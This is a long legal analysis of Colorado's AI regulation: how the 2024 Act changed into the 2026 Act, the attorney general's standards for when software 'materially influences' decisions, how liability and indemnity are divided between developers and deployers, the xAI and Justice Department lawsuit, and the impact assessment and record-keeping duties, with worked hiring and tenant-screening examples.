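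The list of examples makes the test less strict than this. An output can affect the outcome "including by" ranking, scoring or recommending. Those words could simply list ways in which software might affect an outcome, so that someone still has to show that it did. They could also mean that any score the decision-maker took into account has affected the outcome. The end of the list favors the second reading because it refers to altering "how" a decision is made, which concerns the process rather than the result. On that reading, the company in the third version would have to give an explanation to every rejected applicant whose rank the recruiter considered.

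Most commercial tools for judging people produce a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The new threshold probably makes little difference when an organization relies only on that output. It matters when staff also consider other evidence and can say they based their decision on that evidence.

That possibility worries people who want a strong law. An employer could have a recruiter click "confirm" on each of the software's rejections and then describe every one as a human decision. Several trade associations asked for rules that would make this easier. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the attorney general to declare that a tool does not materially influence a decision if a human with authority to override it independently reviews the output. It also wanted to exclude any output meant as "optional reference material." The first request at least requires an independent review, though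 authority to override a ranking doesn't help applicants if nobody uses it. The second would let a company exempt a tool by calling it advisory, even if its recruiters followed the advice every time.

SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked more narrowly for a standard based on human involvement and for recognition that "automated out-sorting for human review" is not material influence. This request is reasonable if a bank's software approves simple applications and sends the rest to an employee who considers them afresh, because the software has not rejected anyone. The ranked list of 200 is different because the software excluded 180 people from human review.

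### The attorney general's two standards

The 2026 Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Many early commenters asked for this clarification. The rules of August 11 left the question open, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards and invited public comment on both.

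The standards differ first in how they define a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, it is one with "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome, and a factor does not become de minimis merely because others counted for more. Under Standard 2, it is any factor that is "not a substantial factor," and an output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The phrase "substantial factor" comes from the 2024 Act, where it could include a small factor. Standard 2 gives "substantial" its ordinary meaning, which raises the threshold.

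The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example of an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as the scores from employees who interviewed the candidate. Suppose there are three interviewers, all four scores count equally, and a candidate needs an average of 75. The interviewers give 80, 82 and 78, and the software gives 40. The average is 70, so the candidate is rejected, even though the interviewers' average was 80. Under Standard 1, the software's score is plainly more than trifling. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the human scores combined had three times the weight. It would probably still lose, because under Standard 2 it also matters whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and the interviewers favored the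 candidate.

The choice of standard matters more when people and software agree on the result. If all three interviewers give 70 and the software gives 60, the candidate fails with or without the software's score. Standard 2 would probably let the employer treat the automated score as de minimis. Under Standard 1, a score that makes up a quarter of the total is unlikely to be trivial, so the candidate has a much better claim to an explanation.

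Both standards contain the same presumption, which decides who has to produce evidence. An output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it constrains the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, and three further conditions hold:

- The output is about the person whom the decision concerns.
- The decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or the organization uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees.
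- The output is consistent with the outcome.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that this description fits most applicant screening tools and résumé-ranking software. It certainly applies to the 180 applicants whose résumés went unread, but less clearly to the 15 whose résumés the recruiter read. A rank of 12 out of 200 looks like a recommendation to hire, which is inconsistent with rejection. However, because there was only one job, any rank below first is in a sense consistent with not getting it.

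A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, it might show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it. It could also show that something else determined the outcome, such as a documented grade-point cut-off that the deployer applies to everyone. Under Standard 2, which concerns the quality of the human review, the decision-maker should have independently analyzed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome, understood the subject, and had authority to decide on that basis.

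The law blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that, given how companies now use these tools, Standard 2 would make it easier to claim that a tool falls outside the law. That seems right, because a recruiter who looks at the score first and then reads the résumé carefully can meet Standard 2 but has no earlier judgment to show under Standard 1. However, Standard 2 fits the statute poorly. Many factors are neither trifling nor substantial, and Standard 2 treats them all as de minimis. The legislature authorized the attorney general to clarify the definition, and an opponent could argue that Standard 2 changes it.

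### The October draft and the rules of November

The October 6 interim draft adopted Standard 2, which Crenshaw welcomed on behalf of the Chamber. It also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as rebuttal evidence, an idea from Standard 1, and allowed other evidence recorded at the time of the decision.

The Chamber still objected to the presumption, especially its condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. It argued that this confuses correlation with causation. The condition is met even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so having a good reviewer or accurate software doesn't help the employer at this stage. The Chamber also pointed out that the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, not just agree with it. It proposed striking the condition and using the rebuttal factors as the test.

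The statistical point is sound. If a reviewer and a tool each get a yes-or-no question right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 68 percent of cases without either influencing the other. But a presumption is only a starting point, and this one is a good place to start because the employer knows what the recruiter read and when, while the rejected applicant does not and the attorney general would have to investigate to find out. The Chamber's alternative would require the attorney general to prove that the recruiter had not really thought about the decision.

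Consumer advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too lenient. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. She was criticizing the rules in general, but Standard 2 is a plausible example. If an employer rebuts the presumption, its tool is not a covered ADMT for that decision, so the employer owes the applicant no explanation or human review under the 2026 Act.

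Weiser's office updated the October draft when it adopted rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), who writes about recruiting, describes the rules as adopted but not yet final in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Staney quotes a presumption that applies when an output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The list of evidence a deployer can use to rebut the presumption now includes having made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output."

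If the condition has moved, the Chamber got the deletion it asked for, but the deletion also broadened the presumption. In October, the presumption did not apply to an employer that decided against the software's advice. Now such an employer apparently has to present evidence that it did so.

In one example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while making the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of this review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

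The list of evidence keeps the main elements of Standard 2 (independent review of substantial information, authority and expertise) and also includes whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. The time factor is the best response so far to the concern that a human may make the decision in name only. A recruiter who reviews 200 résumés in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, and the company's records may show this. A company that bought the software to save time will have trouble arguing that its recruiters then repeated the full review themselves.

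The 2026 Act requires deployers to give notice before using covered ADMT on someone, but whether the tool is covered may depend on how the recruiter later reaches the decision. The cautious course for an employer is to give notice whenever staff will see a score. An employer that wants to keep its tool outside the Act has to record each review as it happens, which will cost many employers more than complying.

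### California's threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also reach fewer tools than Colorado's law. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. That threshold is much higher than Colorado's, as CCIA complained when it asked the attorney general to tighten the Colorado test. Under the California rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

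Those requirements look a lot like Standard 2, but the two states use them differently. A California business whose staff meet them is not covered by the rules on automated decisions, while in Colorado meeting them is evidence against a presumption that the business is covered.

The result is probably the same in both states for the 180 applicants whose résumés nobody read, because no person was involved in rejecting them. Where the hiring manager interviews everyone and also looks at the scores, the employer has no duties under California's rules on automated decisions, but it does have duties under Colorado's unless it can document the review. Having a recruiter merely click "confirm" does not exempt the employer in either state, because California requires the person to analyze the output and Colorado's adopted rules require evidence of an independent review.

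An employer with staff in both states could therefore use one review procedure based on California's definition of human involvement. For its Colorado decisions, it would also have to keep proof that the recruiter followed the procedure and had enough time to do so.

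## The duty to prevent discrimination and who is liable for it

The 2024 Act's central duty required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination." The March draft deletes that duty and leaves discrimination to older laws. It adds only rules on how a developer and a deployer share liability when they break one of those laws. Before the legislature took up the draft, the AI company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department had challenged the 2024 duty in federal court.

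### Reasonable care

Courts use the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases to judge how someone behaved, whatever the result. Suppose the Denver property manager's scoring software subtracts points for gaps in an applicant's work history, and it rejects more women than men because more women have taken time off to raise children. The manager would have met the duty if a careful landlord could not have foreseen the problem. But a manager who read about the problem in the software company's documentation and did nothing could have violated the duty before rejecting anyone.

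The developer's duty was slightly narrower because it covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses." A company that sold tenant-screening software did not have to guard against a customer using it to hire cleaners. The deployer's duty had no such limit. The Colorado General Assembly excused many small deployers from the paperwork but not from the duty, so a landlord with two employees would still have owed applicants reasonable care.

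### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The 2024 Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that resulted from using an AI system and disadvantaged people on a protected ground. The protected grounds were age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other classification that state or federal law protects.

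Software treats women differently if it subtracts points because an applicant is a woman. If it instead subtracts points for a gap in employment, it applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule has a different impact on women. The impact can be unintentional, and people may not notice it until someone compares the results for men and women.

The word "unlawful" narrowed the definition. In hiring, for example, a requirement that screens out more of one group is generally lawful if it is necessary for the job. A trucking company could have used software to reject applicants without a commercial license, whatever the effect on any group. The Act therefore covered outcomes that other laws already prohibited, and added an obligation to take precautions against them.

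There were three exceptions:

- A business could use a system solely to test itself for discrimination or to check its compliance with the law.
- It could use a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."
- The definition did not cover private clubs that are not open to the public.

The second exception became the main target of the lawsuit against the Act. A hospital could have relied on it to find nursing schools with many Black students and advertise jobs there. The exception did not cover software that ranked those students above other applicants, because ranking applicants does not expand the pool.

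### What compliance earned

The Act would have required risk programs, impact assessments and notices. In return, if the attorney general sued a business that had complied with its section of the Act and any rules under it, the court would have presumed that the business had used reasonable care.

If the property manager had produced the risk policy, the assessment and the notices, the attorney general would have needed evidence that the manager was still careless to rebut the presumption. An email in which the manager dismissed the assessment's warning about employment gaps might have been enough. A manager who skipped the assessment would have lost the presumption and violated the Act. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's cases, so it would not have helped the manager if a rejected tenant sued under an ordinary discrimination law.

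This made the central duty milder than it sounds. The 2024 Act did not prescribe a statistical test or set a maximum gap between groups. Landlords often do not know applicants' religions or disabilities, so they cannot compare approval rates across those groups. A business could probably have earned the presumption with a fairly superficial assessment, but even that would have required someone to consider whether the software might discriminate and write down a conclusion.

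### What the older laws still reach

The AI Policy Working Group left both the duty to prevent discrimination and the term "algorithmic discrimination" out of its draft. The draft's title still includes the phrase "regarding consumer protection from unlawful discrimination," which the legislature dropped from the title of the 2026 Act.

The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which covers jobs, housing and businesses open to the public, still applies, as do the federal civil rights laws. These laws prohibit discriminatory decisions whether or not software helped make them. Under one provision of the draft, using ADMT does not excuse discrimination, so the property manager cannot answer a claim by blaming the software. Under another, complying with the draft is not a defense, so the manager cannot defeat a claim by showing that the notices were worded correctly. The draft creates no new right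 to sue, but rejected applicants keep their existing rights.

The draft removes the obligation to look for bias before it harms anyone. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for apartments in a year, and the software approves 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The 2024 Act required the manager to check for this kind of problem, and a competent check would have found it. The draft doesn't require anyone to count approvals by sex. A woman whose application fails must first suspect discrimination, then bring a complaint, and then use the legal process to obtain the figures. Neither the explanation she receives after the rejection nor the further information she can request has to include the approval rate for other women.

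Those figures may not exist, because the draft requires a deployer to keep records showing that it complies with the draft, which has no provision on testing for bias. A business that tests voluntarily may also create evidence against itself, because a plaintiff can ask for the results. The 2024 Act at least excluded self-testing from its definition of discrimination, and it required other businesses to examine their systems too, so a business that did so carefully was not unusual.

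Supporters of the draft can reply that discrimination suits are expensive, so landlords already have a reason to test. Large customers can also demand test results before they buy. Both incentives are real, but they are strongest where people are likely to sue, and a rejected tenant who finds another apartment the following week probably won't.

### Dividing the fault

When someone does sue, the company that made the decision and the company that made the software each have a reason to blame the other. The decision-maker may not understand how the software works, and the software maker has never dealt with the applicant.

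Under the draft's liability section, a developer, a deployer or both may be liable in a suit brought under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. The court divides the fault between them according to their relative responsibility, but it cannot assign any to the person who sued unless existing law already allows that.

The draft doesn't list factors for setting each party's share of fault. A judge would presumably ask who chose to penalize gaps in employment, who knew about the effect on women, and who could have changed the setting. Dividing fault is awkward in claims based on impact, because a plaintiff can win without proving that anyone was at fault.

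A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the decision. If the property manager uses the tenant score to choose a caretaker, the software company is not liable under this section for the result.

The draft preserves the manager's liability for such misuse, "provided that" the developer had supplied the required documentation. This condition fits poorly with the rest of the draft. If the developer never supplied the documentation, the manager could argue for a smaller share, but the developer would still owe nothing because it had not intended the use. The rejected caretaker might then have trouble recovering the full award from anyone.

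### A $100,000 award

Suppose a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the software company and 70 percent to the property manager. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole award from either one, and the one that pays can try to recover the other's share. If both have the money, the final result is the same. If one doesn't, the tenant loses that share under several liability, while the other defendant has to cover it under joint and several liability.

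| Situation | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | Tenant receives $100,000. The software company pays $30,000 and the manager $70,000. | The same, once the two have settled up |
| The manager has only $10,000 | Tenant receives $40,000 | Tenant receives $100,000, of which the software company bears $90,000 |
| The software company has closed and has no money | Tenant receives $70,000 | Tenant receives $100,000, all of it from the manager |

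The March draft creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, so in most cases the tenant bears the risk that one of the defendants cannot pay. This is hard on a tenant who did nothing wrong, but broader joint and several liability would also be hard on a company that had to pay nine-tenths of the award after causing less than a third of the harm.

Disagreement over liability helped defeat both rewrites of the 2024 Act in August 2025. Under joint liability, a software company with a thousand small landlords as customers could have had to pay the damages owed by any landlord who could not pay. A landlord who had bought from a start-up could likewise have had to pay the start-up's share. The working group's draft gives developers what they most needed by making each party liable only for its own share and not holding developers responsible for unintended uses. The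 same section limits developers' power to pass their share on to customers.

### Indemnity clauses

An indemnity clause is a promise in a contract to cover the other side's losses. A software company can write one into its standard license, and a small landlord has little chance of negotiating it away. Under such a clause, the property manager in the example would pay $70,000 to the tenant and then reimburse the software company for its $30,000, so the court's division of fault would have no practical effect.

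The draft voids an indemnity clause to the extent that it covers a party's own discriminatory acts or omissions. The ban applies to both developers and their customers, so a large employer cannot make a small software supplier pay for the employer's share of the liability. A developer that has supplied the required documentation can still enforce an indemnity clause against a customer that used the system for something the developer never intended. Either side can also buy insurance.

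The ban and the rules on dividing fault apply only to liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. If the tenant also wins damages under the federal Fair Housing Act, the draft does not prevent the software company from making the manager reimburse it for those damages. Plaintiffs often bring state and federal claims together, so lawyers who draft licenses will probably try to use this gap.

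### What the legislature changed

The Colorado General Assembly kept the liability section's structure in the 2026 Act but changed a few phrases, two of which could matter a good deal.

Under the draft, a developer may be liable "for a violation of existing law" in a discrimination suit. Discrimination statutes mostly regulate employers, landlords and similar businesses, so a software company could argue that it had violated no existing law because the statute did not apply to it. The 2026 Act drops the quoted words from the opening provision, so a plaintiff can now argue that the legislature meant to make developers liable in their own right. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because a later provision still ties the developer's liability to a "violation of existing law."

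The legislature also removed the words "to that extent" from the indemnity ban. If one clause in a license covers data breaches, copyright claims and discrimination, the draft would void only the part about discrimination. Under the 2026 Act, the "provision" is void, which could mean the whole clause. But the Act preserves other contract terms between businesses, so a court might well enforce the rest. A careful lawyer would avoid the question by putting discrimination in a separate clause.

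The liability section still applies to hospitals and makers of medical devices, but their exemption from other parts of the Act also covers the section that defines "developer," "deployer" and "covered ADMT," which the liability section depends on. A court would probably use the definitions anyway.

### The federal attack on the 2024 duty

In December 2025, two months after the working group first met, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the U.S. attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's preference for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it created an AI Litigation Task Force to do so. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and suggested that the ban could force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration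 needed a court or Congress to get rid of Colorado's.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went to court first. It sued Attorney General Weiser on April 9, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four main arguments:

- **Free speech.** The Act would force xAI to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, especially on race.
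- **Interstate commerce.** The Act would apply wherever a system affected a Colorado resident, so it would regulate a company in California with no Colorado office.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "historical discrimination" had no clear meaning, and the official who enforced the Act would also decide what they meant.
- **Equal protection.** The Act prohibited some discrimination while permitting discrimination that promoted diversity.

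To show that the Act applied to it, xAI argued that Grok was a high-risk system because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. The company put the possible penalty at $20,000 per violation. It also quoted the defendant, Weiser, who said in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

xAI's equal protection argument depends on a selective reading of the diversity exception. The complaint describes the exception as permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity, but omits the words about expanding a pool of applicants. Read in full, the exception covers recruiting more widely and does not let a business prefer one applicant over another by race. It still treats uses of AI differently depending on whether they are meant to increase diversity, which gives xAI some basis for its argument.

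The speech argument is more plausible for Grok's written answers than for a score used to decide whether someone gets an apartment. The Act's duty concerned consequential decisions, which governments have long regulated. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that affected pork farmers in other states. Vagueness was probably a more serious problem for a company like xAI, because the maker of a general chatbot would have had to foresee risks across thousands of uses, while the maker of a tenant-screening product can work out who it might harm.

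The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened against a state's regulation of AI. Weiser did not oppose the department's request to join, and the judge granted it the same day because a federal statute gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important.

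The Justice Department objected to both the diversity exception and the basic requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Its complaint, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, contends that the law would push companies to take race and sex into account, because they would respond to unequal results by adjusting their systems until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

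This argument is stronger than the one about the exception. If the property manager finds that the software approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the simplest way to remove the difference is to give every woman extra points, which is discrimination. But if employment gaps do not predict unpaid rent, the manager could also stop penalizing them for all applicants. The 2024 Act required care to avoid unlawful results, but it did not require equal results. The Justice Department's reasoning would also apply well beyond Colorado, because federal employment law has prohibited unjustified disparate impact since a 1971 Supreme Court decision.

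### How Colorado and its supporters replied

The docket through mid-November showed no answer from the state to either complaint. Weiser's office declined to comment when the Justice Department intervened, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. Weiser had publicly criticized the Act and expected the legislature to replace it, so he had little reason to spend money defending it.

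Advocacy groups were more willing to defend state regulation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* supported the states' power to protect their residents, and noted that 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, had opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, while Governor Polis had supported it. KYGO reported that supporters of the 2024 Act also argued it would let people know when AI was involved in important decisions about them. This is a stronger argument for the notices, which the March draft kept, than for the duty of care.

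The federal campaign probably did not cause the working group to delete the duty. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the Act, and the group published its draft three weeks before xAI sued. LexBlog says the substance of the rewrite came mainly from business pressure and the working group, while the federal challenge sped up the final stage and strengthened the case for a narrower law. The dates fit that account, though the executive order was already three months old when the draft appeared, and the group's members must have known about it.

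### The order of April 27

Three days after the Justice Department joined, all the parties got a court order that they had asked for together. It was an agreed pause, and the magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, did not rule on whether the 2024 Act was constitutional. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) works in two steps:

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law, within 28 days after "final adoption" of the attorney general's rules.
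- The attorney general may not investigate or bring an enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The order covers the 2024 Act and "any legislation replacing or amending" it in the same session, which includes the 2026 Act. It is not limited to xAI, so it protects every developer and deployer. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes it more narrowly, as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI.

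The protection is permanent for violations that occur during the pause. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, the attorney general could never pursue a deployer over a notice it failed to send on or before March 15. The order delays only the attorney general's power to enforce the law, which still takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) concludes that the pause makes the effective date uncertain. The order also does not stop a rejected tenant from suing under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the new rules on dividing fault and on indemnity would apply in such a suit to decisions made from January 1.

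The order may also have covered a gap between the two laws. The 2026 Act does not repeal the 2024 text until January 1, 2027, and it has no clause postponing the duties due to start on June 30, 2026. Lawyers and journalists generally treat those duties as if they never took effect. On a literal reading, the duties applied for six months, but the attorney general could not have enforced them.

### The case in December 2026

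The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. As of November 16, xAI had not asked for an injunction, and the only filing since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

xAI's deadline depends on what counts as final adoption. Weiser's office adopted rules on November 19, but Staney describes them as not yet final. If that date counts, xAI must file by December 17, 2026. If it doesn't, the 28 days have not started.

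xAI will also need a different complaint. EPIC expects the 2026 Act to make some or all of the claims moot, meaning that the court would have nothing left to decide, and the National Law Review thinks this is true of many of them. The equal protection claims look weakest, because the legislature removed both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception. xAI could still object that the new law compels developers to supply documentation, or that "materially influence" is too vague.

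To sue, xAI would first have to show that the 2026 Act applies to Grok despite the exclusion for general chatbots. xAI told the court in April that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés, which helps it argue that the Act covers Grok. If xAI keeps that position, claiming the exclusion later will be harder.

Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Polis signed its replacement.

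## Risk management programs, impact assessments and reports

To support its duty of reasonable care, the 2024 Act required a deployer to adopt a policy for managing the risk of discrimination, assess its high-risk systems, review them every year and tell the attorney general about any discrimination it discovered. The March draft removes these four requirements. It instead requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years to show that they complied with the draft's other duties.

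### The risk management program

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly required deployers to run a "risk management policy and program" for their high-risk systems. The program had to set out the deployer's principles, processes and personnel for identifying, documenting and mitigating foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The deployer had to keep reviewing and updating it for as long as it used the system. One program could cover several systems.

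The property manager in Denver might have adopted the principle that the scoring software should not penalize applicants for anything unrelated to paying rent. The process might have been a quarterly comparison of men's and women's approval rates, with the head of leasing responsible for it. A policy against discrimination would not have met the requirement if it assigned nobody a task.

The program had to be "reasonable," considering the deployer's circumstances and published guidance, of which the statute named two sources. The first, the AI Risk Management Framework, is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A landlord following it would put someone in charge of the software, work out whom it could harm, measure whether it did, and deal with the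 worst problems first. The second, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI as a whole, including its leadership, internal audits and record-keeping. Outside bodies can certify that an organization meets it.

A deployer could instead use another recognized framework that was at least as strict as the Act, or one that the attorney general designated. Following a framework also counted toward an affirmative defense if the attorney general sued. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe how to manage a risk but leave most judgments about the result to the organization. For example, neither sets a limit on how much a landlord's approval rates for men and women may differ.

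Whether a program was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size and complexity, the systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. A national company that scored 100,000 applicants a year from their bank records would have needed a much more thorough program than a local firm that used little more than a credit score. This flexibility was fair to smaller businesses, but it made knowing when they had done enough hard for all businesses. The attorney general could have adopted rules on what a program had to contain, which might have reduced the uncertainty.

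### The impact assessment

An impact assessment covered one system or a set of comparable systems. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had to complete an assessment for a system it deployed, repeat it at least once a year, and complete another within ninety days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available. That term meant a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

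If the software company had released a version on October 1 that also scored applicants on their social media posts, the property manager would have had until December 30 to assess it and could have used it on applicants in the meantime. Software that kept learning after installation did not need a new assessment for a change if the deployer had planned for that change in its first assessment and the technical documentation described it.

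The assessment had seven required parts. The table shows what the property manager might have written in each.

| Required content | Possible entry for the tenant-scoring software |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits | The software scores applicants for 240 apartments from 0 to 100. Staff reject anyone below 60. Applicants get an answer in a day instead of a week. |
| Foreseeable risks of discrimination and steps taken to reduce them | The software subtracts points for gaps in work history, which may disadvantage women. The software company has switched this factor off at our request. |
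| Categories of data that go in, and the outputs | Credit history, income, past evictions and work history go in. A score and a list of reasons come out. |
| Categories of data used to customize the system | None. We use the standard version. |
| Measures of performance and known limitations | Of the tenants we accepted, 94 percent paid on time last year. We do not know how many rejected applicants would have paid. |
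| Steps taken to inform people | The application form states that we use scoring software. |
| Monitoring and safeguards once in use | The head of leasing rereads 20 rejections a month and can overturn them. |

An assessment that followed a substantial modification also had to state how far the deployer's use of the system had matched the developer's intentions.

The second entry in an assessment could have done the most good, because it might have led the manager to have a harmful setting switched off. But every entry in the table could be accurate even if nobody had compared approval rates for men and women. The Act required an analysis of the risks, but only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer." A manager who knew little about the software could have written a short assessment, although developers had to supply documentation to help deployers complete it.

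Deployers also had a separate duty, closer to testing, to review each system at least once a year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. A large landlord probably could not have done this without looking at which applicants were accepted and rejected. But the Act did not specify a method for the review or expressly require a written report of it.

An assessment that a deployer had completed for another law also counted under the 2024 Act if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. The deployer had to keep every assessment and the related records for at least three years after it last deployed the system.

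### Reports to the attorney general

If a deployer discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within ninety days of the discovery. A property manager who discovered this on September 1 would have had until November 30 at the latest.

Developers could be required to report sooner, because their ninety-day reporting period began when their own testing showed that a deployed system had caused discrimination or was "reasonably likely" to have done so, or when a deployer sent them a credible report of discrimination. They had to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to all the deployers and other developers they knew were using the system.

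The property manager had to report the discrimination to the attorney general but not to the software company. Most managers would presumably have called the company to get the problem fixed. But if one switched to another product without telling the company why, the company might not have found out, and its other customers might have kept using the same faulty setting.

The reporting duty also gave businesses a reason not to look carefully for discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination was unlawful by definition, so reporting it came close to admitting a violation. A manager who found that the software approved 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women could have decided that the gap had a lawful explanation and reported nothing. The annual review made it harder to avoid finding the gap, but the manager still decided whether it counted as discrimination.

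The attorney general could also require deployers to hand over their risk policy, impact assessments and related records within ninety days, and developers to hand over the documentation they gave customers. The attorney general did not need to suspect a violation. The statute exempted these documents from the state's open records law and let businesses disclose them without waiving attorney-client privilege. It did not protect the notices of discovered discrimination in this way, which may have been another reason businesses disliked them.

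Deployers did not have to file assessments routinely, so most would have stayed in their files. But the attorney general could have requested them and, for example, compared those from twenty landlords who used the same software. Under the March draft, Attorney General Weiser's office would have to rely mainly on complaints and on its ordinary powers to investigate suspected violations of the consumer protection law.

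### Small deployers

The 2024 Act excused many deployers with fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees from the risk management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the public statement about their systems. These deployers still had to notify people, explain adverse decisions and report any discrimination they discovered.

A business with fewer than 50 full-time employees was exempt from the program and assessment duties only if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. If the developer had given it an impact assessment with much the same content as the Act required, the business also had to make that assessment available to consumers. These conditions applied for as long as the business used the system, so a property firm would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment once it hired its fiftieth full-time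 employee.

The small-business exemption had a badly written condition, which required that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. The legislature probably meant to exclude systems that learned from the business's own records. Read literally, though, the condition also excluded software that never changed after installation, so a landlord with two employees and a fixed scoring formula might have needed a full assessment.

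The relief for small deployers could also leave a system without any impact assessment. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for an assessment, as far as feasible, but did not have to complete one themselves. If the developer had not completed one, a small landlord apparently still qualified for the relief without having an assessment to pass on.

The AI Policy Working Group's draft removes these duties, so it does not need the exemption for small deployers. Most small deployers would never have had to do the most expensive work under the 2024 Act, so they gain less from the draft than complaints about the Act suggest. The draft frees them from the duty of reasonable care and from reporting to the attorney general, but it makes them keep compliance records, which the Act did not require of exempt businesses. The draft helps larger organizations more. A school district with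 200 employees, for example, was too big for the exemption but might well have had nobody who knew how to assess software.

### Three years of records

Under the March draft, a deployer must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years from the date of each consequential decision. Examples in the draft include system version numbers, change logs and documentation of "material mitigation changes". The last example looks like a leftover, since the draft doesn't require deployers to mitigate anything.

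Suppose the property manager rejects a woman's application on March 1, 2027. The manager's file might contain the public notice, the explanation sent to her, the date it was sent and the software version. If she complains a year later that she never received an explanation, the file should be enough to resolve the complaint.

If a woman who was denied an apartment complains that the software disadvantages women, the property manager's file of explanations will not help much, because it shows who was rejected but not what share of women got an apartment. A log of changes to the software could be more useful. If it showed that the software company started penalizing employment gaps in January, and the manager's rejections of women rose in February, an investigator would know to examine that change.

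The draft also changes how long records must be kept. If a landlord had used a system from July 2026 to June 2036, the 2024 Act would have required it to keep the first impact assessment until June 2039. Under the draft, the landlord can destroy the records of a March 2027 decision in March 2030, even if it still uses the software. Three years is probably long enough for a dispute about one application, but not for tracing how a system has changed over a decade.

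A developer would have to keep each record for three years after creating it. A software company could therefore delete a change log from January 2027 in January 2030, even if landlords were still using the version it described. A landlord's file on a decision in 2031 might then list a version whose change log no longer existed.

The Colorado General Assembly kept these periods in the 2026 Act but made the list of records developers keep firmer. A developer's records "include" version identifiers, change logs and the update notices it sends to deployers, whereas a deployer's records only "may include" such items. The legislature also limited the developer's records to those needed to show compliance with the section on developers, rather than with the whole law.

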